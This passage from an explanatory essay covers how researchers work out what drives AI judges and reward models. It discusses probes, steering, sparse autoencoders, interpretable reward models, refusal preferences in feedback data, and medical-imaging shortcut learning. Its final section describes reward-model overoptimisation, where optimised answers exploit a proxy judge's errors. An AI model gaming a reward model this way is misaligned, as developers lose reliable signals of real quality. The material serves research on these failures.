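A control can prevent some false accusations of bias. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that the assistant behind an answer was, for example, Muslim or a refugee. These notes changed a few verdicts, but a note calling the assistant a software engineer changed about as many. The models seem to have reacted to having a note at all, not to the group it named. This doesn't show that they treat those groups fairly in real applications, where names and dialects, not an added sentence, indicate identity.

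### Cues that nobody tests

Testers can also miss grounds altogether. The birdwatchers fooled by a tailless wader wouldn't have put "tail" on a list of cues to test. A program can draw up a longer list than a person can, but Arcuschin and colleagues' program still tests only the cues a language model proposes after reading 30 cases. In *BiasScope* (2026), a second model studies a judge's wrong verdicts and the judge's explanations of them, then suggests biases that might account for the errors. This helps when someone knows which verdicts are wrong, but it won't reveal a cue that the second model also overlooks.

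Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. Sibley observed that a pale colour can make one vase delicate and another insipid. If a model responded to colour this way, making the colour paler might improve as many verdicts as it worsened, and the average shift would be close to zero. A tester could look for these effects by changing two features together, but 50 features make 1,225 pairs, and each pair needs its own set of edited cases.

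The features that make an essay good are also the hardest to change separately. A date is easy to swap, but removing an essay's "voice" also changes its vocabulary, rhythm and probably its argument. The experiments are therefore much better at finding cues that shouldn't matter than at explaining correct verdicts. When the dates were swapped, GPT-4o may have kept its verdict on as many as 70 of the 100 pairs of factual answers, and the experiment doesn't show what decided those verdicts.

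## What interpretability methods find inside a judging model

When swapping labels doesn't change a model's verdict on an essay, researchers can examine the model's internal computations between reading the essay and marking it to find out what determines the verdict.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations. The model generates its verdict from the last token's activations, so these matter most. Anyone can record activations if the developer has published the model's weights. Interpreting them is harder, because a single number rarely has one clear meaning.

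### What a probe can read

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers apply similar formulas to brain scans to work out what information the brain represents at a given moment. To build a probe for essay quality, a researcher runs the model on essays that people have marked, records the last token's activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer, and finds the weights that best predict the human marks:

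$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

This is the formula that Goldberg used to imitate clinicians, with activations in place of test scales. The researcher has to test it on new essays because there are usually far more activations than essays, so the formula could fit the original essays perfectly without capturing a real pattern.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, built such probes for 25 language models as they scored 75 answers from a Taiwanese test of students' English. Each probe learned from all but one of the answers to a task and then predicted the mark of the remaining one, and the researchers repeated this until they had a prediction for every answer. They measured accuracy with

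$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average mark. At each model's best layer, R² averaged 0.77 for full essays, 0.63 for emails and 0.43 for short answers.

Picking the best of up to 42 layers makes a probe look better than it is. Huang and colleagues therefore shuffled the marks 1,000 times and recalculated the results. After they corrected for the number of layers, the probes did better with the real marks than with the shuffled ones in all 25 models for the essays and in 22 for the emails, but in only 9 for the short answers.

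Shuffling rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the probe detects quality. If the better essays are also longer, a probe that detects only length will also beat the shuffled marks. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) therefore compares its probes with a baseline that uses only essay length and average sentence and word length. The paper reports that the probes did not generalize from one collection of learners' writing to another. They may have relied partly on peculiarities of the collection they were trained on.

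Other probes have transferred better. In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. They found that information about essay quality builds up gradually over the layers, and that probes partly transfer between essay questions even when the marking rubrics differ. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. The models evidently represent something that correlates with good marks and doesn't depend on a single question.

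Even a probe that found real quality would show only that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it to choose a mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a similar case. Probes can tell true statements from false ones in a model's early and middle layers, but the model may still give a false answer. In the models Huang and colleagues studied, the information about human marks usually faded before the final layer. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, a probe on the last layer did worse than guessing the average mark.

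### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing it and seeing whether the verdict changes. In one method, activation patching, they run the model on a strong essay and save its activations at one layer. They then run it on a weak essay, replacing the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the weak essay gets a higher mark than before, something in the copied activations affects the mark.

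In another method, called steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers, or "direction", to the activations. Huang and colleagues used it to test whether a model that marks with a rubric treats grammar, vocabulary and the other criteria separately. They took 26 good answers and had a language model spoil each of them on one criterion at a time. In one grammar version, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give". Two trained examiners, working separately, correctly named the spoiled criterion in all 104 versions. The researchers then found a direction for each criterion by subtracting averages:

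$$d_{\text{grammar}} = \text{mean}(h_{\text{original}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{grammar spoiled}})$$

In the two longer tasks these directions differed from each other, so the models do represent some of the criteria separately.

The researchers next added each direction to the model's activations while it marked the spoiled answers. They measured the change in the expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by the probability the model gives each. For example, if adding a direction changes the probabilities of 3 and 4 from 0.5 each to 0.3 and 0.7, the expected mark rises from 3.5 to 3.7.

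For five of the six criteria, adding the criterion's own direction raised the expected mark, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. If the model used the grammar direction to judge grammar, adding that direction should raise the mark of an answer with spoiled grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does. But matching directions raised the mark by an average of only 0.0074 points more than mismatched ones, less than 2% of the effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect of the six, whatever was wrong with the answer. The direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect on the mark, although it was one of the most distinct.

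The researchers also steered with the direction that their probes had used to predict the human marks. Although this direction best matched the examiners' judgment, steering with it raised the models' own marks by 0.13 points on average, less than the rubric directions did at every strength tested.

This is good evidence against reading a model's separate marks for grammar and vocabulary as separate judgments, at least for the models tested. They were fairly small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and had none of the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. The median correlation between their marks and the human ones was only 0.41. The seven models that agreed best with people showed the same pattern, but a strong commercial judge might not. Human examiners also let their overall impression affect their marks for separate criteria. The answers had only overall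 marks from people, so Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models blurred the criteria more than people do.

Steering can also push a model into a state that no real essay would produce, so the changed mark may not reflect how the model marks essays. Even steering in random directions lowered the marks by about 0.1 points, so researchers need to compare any effect with that of a random direction. Zuo and colleagues identified individual "essay scoring neurons", whose activity correlates strongly with essay scores and is sensitive to targeted intervention.

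### Finding features that nobody named

A probe finds only what the researcher decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that extracts features from activations without anyone specifying them first. It converts the activations h into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild h by adding up fixed directions, one for each entry that isn't zero:

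$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of text, to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty. If λ is zero, the network can use thousands of features for every text, and few of them are likely to mean anything. If λ is very large, the network turns nearly every feature off and rebuilds the activations badly. At values in between, the network does best with directions that recur in many texts, and researchers hope that these correspond to recognisable ideas. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

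The features have no names at first. To label one, researchers usually collect texts in which it is strongly active and ask a language model what the texts have in common. A sparse autoencoder can therefore suggest grounds that nobody thought to test, whereas the experiments with labels and dates could only test grounds that researchers already had in mind. But the verdict may not depend on an active feature, just as it may not depend on information that a probe finds. To learn whether it does, researchers still have to change the feature and see whether the verdict changes.

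### Reward models built from features

Developers can avoid that last problem by building a judge whose score comes only from the features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama 3 language model in half, discarded the upper layers and attached a sparse autoencoder to the middle. The score is a weighted sum of the active features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

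They trained this model, which they call SARM, on pairs of answers in the usual way. In its larger version, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any one answer. They used GPT-4o to label the features, and report these four as examples:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
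| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The weights have the signs a developer would want. But a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activity, so the weights alone don't show which features matter most.

Making the model interpretable did not lower its overall accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the larger SARM scored 73.6, while Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model, scored 71.8 and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. SARM did slightly worse than Skywork on the safety questions (91.3 against 94.2). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random weights, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the trained features seem to help.

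The weighted sum explains the last step of the calculation exactly, but not how the earlier steps determine which features activate. Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed but continued to train the layers below it, which could have learned to activate a well-rewarded feature for new reasons. If long answers tended to win in the training pairs, for example, the layers might learn to activate "ethical considerations" whenever an answer was long. The sum would still correctly attribute the higher score to that feature, but a developer who trusted the label would be misled about why the answer scored well.

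Some of the feature labels look doubtful. The feature labeled "ethical considerations" activates on texts that include an offer to answer any other questions and a suggestion to discuss equality and respect instead. Chatbots often use such phrases when they refuse requests, so the feature may respond to polite refusals as much as to ethics. The feature labeled "derogatory and offensive" activates on a mild joke about a bartender and on advice to live frugally and use an alias.

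Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature in their model. This raised the scores of the preferred answers to safety questions and left the scores of all other answers largely unchanged. Since the score is a sum, a larger positive weight must raise it wherever the feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows where the feature is active. The other answers included rejected answers to safety questions and answers on every other subject, so a rise in the scores of some of those rejected answers could have gone unnoticed in the large mixed group.

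Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use a sparse autoencoder with less computation, because they don't retrain the language model. They count how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected answers, then keep the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For a new answer, they measure how far its activations point along each of these 256 directions, and a small neural network turns the measurements into a score. They compare this method with two alternatives on two sets of answers about safety and one about truthfulness. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly.

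| What the scoring network received | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| The chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Using only the chosen directions barely reduced accuracy. But random directions came within three points, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen features are the ones that matter. Information about which answer people prefer seems to be spread so widely through the activations that even random directions capture most of it.

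Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training data for another language model. The version with chosen directions gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the one with all the activations. They suggest that its features hold up better on new kinds of text, which is plausible, but the differences are small.

### Harm and refusal

A reward model that gives low scores to harmful answers may be responding to the harm, or only to the lack of a refusal. The two are hard to tell apart because the harmless answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal. A reward model that had only learned to reward refusals would look safe on such requests, but it would also reward a chatbot for refusing to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and it might miss dangerous advice in an answer to an innocent question.

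Some evidence on this comes from the human choices between pairs of answers that reward models learn from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven collections of these choices. They used a separate language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the differences, with about four features active for a typical pair. GPT-5 labelled each feature from five examples. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

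Preferences about refusals differed between the collections. In one called HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, answers that refused a request won 31 points less often, the largest effect the researchers found there. A developer who trains one reward model on both collections gives it contradictory examples.

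On LMArena, answers that avoided sexual content won 14 points less often, and this did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer refused. So a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain visitors' preference for sexual content, and researchers can measure the two separately.

Movva and colleagues then reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, and other results didn't get worse. This intervention on the training data shows that those pairs had helped teach the original model to score unsafe answers higher. It doesn't show that the new model detects harm, because a model that had only learned to score refusals higher might improve on the same questions.

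### Beauty

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) compared how different image models represent the same photographs. One model was trained on images alone, and the others on images with captions. For each photograph, the study found the other photographs with the closest representations in each model, then measured how much these sets overlapped between models. The overlap was greater for photographs classed as aesthetically good in a public dataset than for those classed as poor or ambiguous.

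Rusnak argues that this supports the realist view that the form of beautiful images has a basis in the physical world and isn't only a product of social values. But the finding has simpler explanations. Attractive photographs tend to be in focus and have a clear subject, which should help any two models agree about what they show. Rusnak also points out that people mostly post and share pictures they find attractive, so the models have probably learned from more of them. Either would produce the same result even if standards of beauty were entirely cultural. Comparing good and bad photographs of the same subjects, all equally sharp, would help separate these explanations. Rusnak's comparison also involves no verdicts, so it can't identify the grounds for any.

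In *From Concepts to Judgments*, Liu and Wagemans (2026) use a judge that scores pictures on concepts people have chosen. For each concept, such as the rule of thirds (a guideline for where to place the subject of a picture), a user supplies pictures that show it and pictures that don't. About 100 pictures are enough. A probe learns to separate the two groups, and its weights give a direction for that concept. The judge's score is a weighted sum of how far a picture lies along each direction.

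Sibley argued that no one can establish that a vase is delicate by scoring its features one at a time and adding up the results. Liu and Wagemans report that adding up concepts predicts people's average ratings of photographs and artworks well, although an average rating is a cruder judgment than "delicate". A small gap remained between this judge and less interpretable ones. To narrow it, they trained a second formula to predict the first one's errors from all 1,024 numbers that an image model produces for each picture:

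$$\text{score} = \text{sum over named concepts} + \text{correction}$$

The correction can use any information in those 1,024 numbers, and nobody has identified what it uses. A photographer who asks why a picture scored badly can still see how much of the score comes from the named concepts.

### How much the named features explain

Movva and colleagues separate the explained part of a judge from the rest more clearly than most accounts do. They tested how well their features predict which answer people chose, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and a conventional reward model averaged 0.766. The researchers report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

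That is impressive for about four features per pair, but it doesn't mean the features explain 67% of the reward model's verdicts. The features and the reward model were both used to predict people's choices, and two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons. To explain the reward model, researchers would have to use the features to predict its scores, then change those features in the answers and check whether the scores change as predicted. Movva and colleagues say their features may only correlate with people's choices. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, where correctness may matter more than any of their features.

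The number also depends on the labels. A developer who reads "refuses user's request" needs to know that the feature tracks refusals. Movva and colleagues tested each label by giving it to a language model with 300 new pairs of answers and asking which answer in each pair showed the feature more. They kept the label if the model's choices correlated with the feature's activity more than chance would explain. This test is easy to pass, because with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and that accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's activity.

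Movva and colleagues also compared the active features with annotators' written reasons for preferring an answer, which were available for one collection. 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is reassuring, although the reasons annotators state may not be the grounds for their judgments. Three outside researchers also judged all 47 features they reviewed to be interpretable, and 41 to be helpful. But a label can be easy to understand and still be wrong. Movva and colleagues recommend treating labels as a starting point and reading the examples behind them.

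*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used a harder test on labels that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons. The researchers used the labels to pick the neurons that best fitted a concept, such as place names. They then intervened on those neurons and checked whether the model's answers changed as expected if the neurons represented that concept, for example when it had to name a country's capital. Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random, and much worse than neurons chosen by correlating their activity with the relevant words. Newer models probably write better labels, but a label can still correctly describe the texts that activate a neuron and be wrong about what the neuron does.

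### A faithful explanation is still about the model

Suppose that researchers solved all these problems and had a complete, faithful explanation of a very reliable essay judge. They might think that they had also discovered what makes an essay good. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. They write about models that scientists use to study nature. They call the phenomenon f, the model that predicts it h, and the explanation of the model g:

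$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its outputs with what happens, and they test an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test examines how the phenomenon being judged works, so improving the model's accuracy or the explanation's precision can't show that the model works the same way as the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin illustrate this with medical images. A model's failure at a new hospital can expose some misleading cues. But suppose that sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position for their X-rays. The diagnoses of a model that relies on the position will then match those of a model that relies on the disease, and adding patients won't distinguish the two. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would show which cue the model used, but somebody would have to arrange that case, and they would need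 to know something about the disease that is in neither the model's record nor its explanation.

Even without a misleading cue, two models could be right about every possible case while one works as the phenomenon does and the other reaches the same answers by a different route. Both would be perfectly reliable, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who had only one of them couldn't tell from its reliability and the faithfulness of its explanation whether that explanation describes nature or just the model.

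A model that grades essays might agree with good teachers on every essay tested, and a faithful explanation might trace its grades to varied vocabulary. A school using the model would then know how it grades, but not whether varied vocabulary makes essays good. If teachers told pupils to use more varied vocabulary, the essays might get worse while the model's grades went up.

Movva and colleagues found that, in one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. They couldn't have explained this from the feature alone. When they read the conversations, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

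Oh and Jin consider two replies. Reliabilists may say that accurate predictions are enough, and Oh and Jin agree if prediction is the only goal. For example, a school that only needs its essays ranked doesn't need a theory of good writing. The other reply is to build the right structure into the model. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test does something similar. It divides writing ability into parts, and a language model's rating can affect the total score only through the part it belongs to. Explaining the score by those parts is correct, but the test's designers chose the parts. As Oh and Jin point out, finding such a structure in a model is not a discovery, because people put it there as an assumption.

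A stronger reply, drawing on Rusnak's paper, is that Oh and Jin set the standard of proof too high. Two perfect models that work differently are possible but may be unlikely. Rusnak discusses a principle, from research comparing brains with neural networks, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many methods can tell an essay from a blank page, but far fewer could match good teachers on every style and subject, including essays written to fool the judge. If models with different designs and training data all came to rely on the same features, and those features kept working on new kinds of writing, the most likely explanation might be that the features are related to quality. Scientists accept many theories on this kind of evidence, and Goldman allows that a justified belief can be false.

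This seems right, so a faithful explanation can be some evidence about good writing. But the claim that few methods would work is also a claim about writing, and it needs evidence from outside the model. Oh and Jin already accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses when independent evidence supports them. Agreement between today's language models is not very independent evidence, because they learn from much of the same text, and the three that marked university assignments shared their largest error.

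Essays are also harder to check than X-rays. Doctors can confirm with a laboratory test that the patient in the unusual position is ill. The equivalent essay would have a rich vocabulary and no other merits, and someone would have to judge that it was bad. Several teachers could do that and would probably agree, which would give the school better evidence about whether vocabulary makes writing good, though most of that evidence would come from the teachers.

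## Accurate models whose grounds came to light later

An essay with a rich vocabulary and no other merits would expose a judge that responds only to vocabulary, but a school may have few such essays. In an invented example, a school has 1,000 pairs of essays, and the better essay is also the longer one in 900 of them. Judge A responds to quality but makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs. Judge B always picks the longer essay.

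| | Pairs | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better essay is longer | 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Better essay is shorter | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both judges score 90%. Testing can tell them apart, but only if someone thinks to sort the pairs by length or notices what B's 100 mistakes have in common. Checking whether each judge repeats its verdicts on a second run is also sensible, but it would favour B, the wrong judge. If A's mistakes fall on random pairs each time, A repeats only 82% of its verdicts (0.9² + 0.1²), while B repeats all of them.

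Suppose the pupils then hear that long essays do well, and pad their work until length is unrelated to quality. A is still right 90% of the time, but B falls to 50%. If weak writers pad more than strong ones, B's accuracy drops below 50%.

B uses length as a shortcut. Researchers call a network's tendency to rely on such cues shortcut learning, an idea that *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits Geirhos and colleagues with formalising. We know what B responds to because we made B up, but researchers have had to find out afterwards what real models respond to. Some of the best-documented cases come from medicine.

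### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.8 million photographs of the back of the eye to predict risk factors for heart disease. It also predicted the patient's sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Given pairs of one man and one woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) call this "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas.

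Eye specialists guessed at what the network was detecting. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists ideas ranging from the geometry of the blood vessels to traces of mascara. The right answer mattered because a network that relied on mascara would fail on women who wore none.

Dieck and colleagues built their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test some of these ideas. One was that women's retinas might show a pattern because most women have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would lack this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from them as female, so the researchers dropped the idea.

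They then covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. The score changed most when the square covered areas around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This drew their attention to the angles between the blood vessels there, which differ on average between men and women.

To test how well people could do with this cue, they put a quiz online. It explained the angles, gave visitors 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar's novice chick sexers reached 84% after reading a single sheet. Either people are bad at judging the angles or, more likely, the network also uses a lot of other information.

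In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) searched more systematically by altering photographs until a network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick blood vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc. The researchers turned such observations into 14 measurements and compared men's and women's eyes in 100 new photographs. Nine measurements differed significantly, and five of those differed again in another 400 photographs.

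The differences were much smaller in the second set. Men had more vessel branches by 1.07 standard deviations in the first set, but by only 0.27 in the second. Features that pass a first test are selected partly by chance, so their effects tend to shrink in new data. The largest difference in the second set was 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurement follows a bell curve, that feature alone would identify the man in a random pair of one man and one woman only about 58% of the time.

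Delavari and colleagues showed that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but not that the network uses these differences. They argue that it must, because it led them to the differences, but this doesn't follow. They didn't change only the vessels in a photograph and check whether the network's classification changed. The team therefore overstates the result when it says, as quoted in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), that the work "opens the black box of AI".

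In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues still describe the features behind the networks' success as elusive. Their formula combines 42 measurements, including colours, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc. It reaches an AUC of about 0.80 in people over 40, well below the networks' 0.97, although the two figures come from different populations.

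Researchers found out where a network fails without knowing which cue it uses. Korot and colleagues' network was right 86.5% of the time on new photographs from the study that supplied its training data, and 78.6% of the time on photographs from a London eye hospital. At the hospital, it was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and for 69.4% of those with a diseased fovea. A user could learn from these results for which photographs to distrust the network.

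### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. The network performed much worse on X-rays from Indiana (AUC 0.815) than on new X-rays from the two institutions it was trained on (AUC 0.931).

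The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of all the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of the others. A model that could tell the institutions apart could therefore predict pneumonia well without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by institution alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify where an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

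This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the two institutions varied. When both institutions had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those institutions and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut raised the network's score on the usual test, which uses new X-rays from the training institutions, but made the network worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but all four unbalanced training sets gave the same pattern.

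That network's original AUC of 0.931 was misleading, because the network could raise its score on the pooled test by recognising where an X-ray came from. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 among the NIH's, so its 0.815 in Indiana was about as good as its results within either institution.

The problem remains when a model is tested at a single hospital. Another network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or the wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

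Testing a model at many hospitals can also fail to reveal a flaw. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that detected tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss newly arrived patients who had no tube yet.

Removing the known cues doesn't prove that none remain. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, removed several cues that earlier researchers had found, such as large age differences between the groups and traces of low-quality image files. Its networks still learned to recognise the source of the data. The study suggests that one hospital might have used a particular machine only for COVID patients, so that its "signature" revealed the diagnosis.

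### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which most radiologists had assumed nobody could do. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain how the networks identified patients' race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. When the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients in one dataset was still 0.96. A ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole. The networks even performed well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell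 they were X-rays. The researchers concluded that they couldn't isolate the cue.

The grounds remained unknown even after a large team had searched for them. Researchers have since found part of the answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes a 2023 study that predicted race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. A 2024 study found that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contributed a lot.

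*An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence* found that networks predicting race from heart scans relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and that cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute racial differences in X-rays to how hospitals take the images, not to patients' anatomy. Their system compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. But its top answer was correct only 47% of the time on their own test, so its finding about race adds little evidence. Differences in equipment can't be the whole explanation, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks could still predict race when all the images came from one type of machine.

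A network that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability", but they hadn't tested this. Sutariya and Petersen, who are more cautious, cite work in which models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs. They also report that racial gaps in missed diagnoses tend to disappear after researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

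The choice of measure can hide a difference between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 299 chest X-ray models on patients from two hospitals. The AUC did not differ significantly by race in any model. But with the same cut-off score for every patient, the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. A model can rank patients equally well within each group while giving one group higher scores overall. The difference in false alarms doesn't prove that the models respond to race, because the groups may differ in other ways.

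### From X-rays to essays

These models made factual judgments. Hospitals record a patient's sex and reported race. The pneumonia labels came from written reports, but doctors can examine a patient again. A school has no comparable way to check that one essay is better than another.

Shortcuts can arise in the same way, though. Training rewards the use of any cue that predicts the label, whether the label is a diagnosis or a teacher's mark. Suppose a developer trains a model to mark essays from two schools, and the school with higher marks teaches all its pupils to open with a quotation. The model could learn to give higher marks to essays that open with a quotation and still do well on new essays from both schools. The developer could copy Zech and colleagues' experiment by training on essays chosen so that both schools have the same spread of marks, then checking whether the model does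 better at a third school.

The third school would be a weaker check than Indiana was. If its teachers also favor quotations, the marker's grades will match theirs for the wrong reason. It's also harder to say what counts as a shortcut, because an apt quotation can make an essay better, while a metal token is clearly not part of pneumonia.

### When the judge becomes a target

The technicians at Mount Sinai didn't place metal tokens to raise pneumonia scores, but developers do train a chatbot to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Even without deliberate deception, this training favors responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

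Suppose that a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, they are unrelated, and the average error is zero. On a typical answer, the reward model is as likely to score too high as too low. A developer now generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner scores about 2.5 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally:

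$$\text{average error of the winner} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.25$$

The winner's true lead over the average is half its measured lead. The same effect exaggerated the retinal differences that Delavari and colleagues measured in their first set of photographs.

Selection still improves the answers in this example, but it stops doing so when training leads to changes that raise the score while lowering the quality, such as padding an answer that was already long enough. Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgments than they could get from people, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxy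 and used the gold model to check whether the answers improved. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

For reinforcement learning, in which a model is repeatedly adjusted to earn higher rewards, their formula for the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. α reflects how much the early training helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and is back to zero when d is about 12.2. A developer who watched only the proxy's score could see steady improvement throughout.

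The gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment measures distance from a model's preferences rather than people's. It also doesn't show how much additional human data would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

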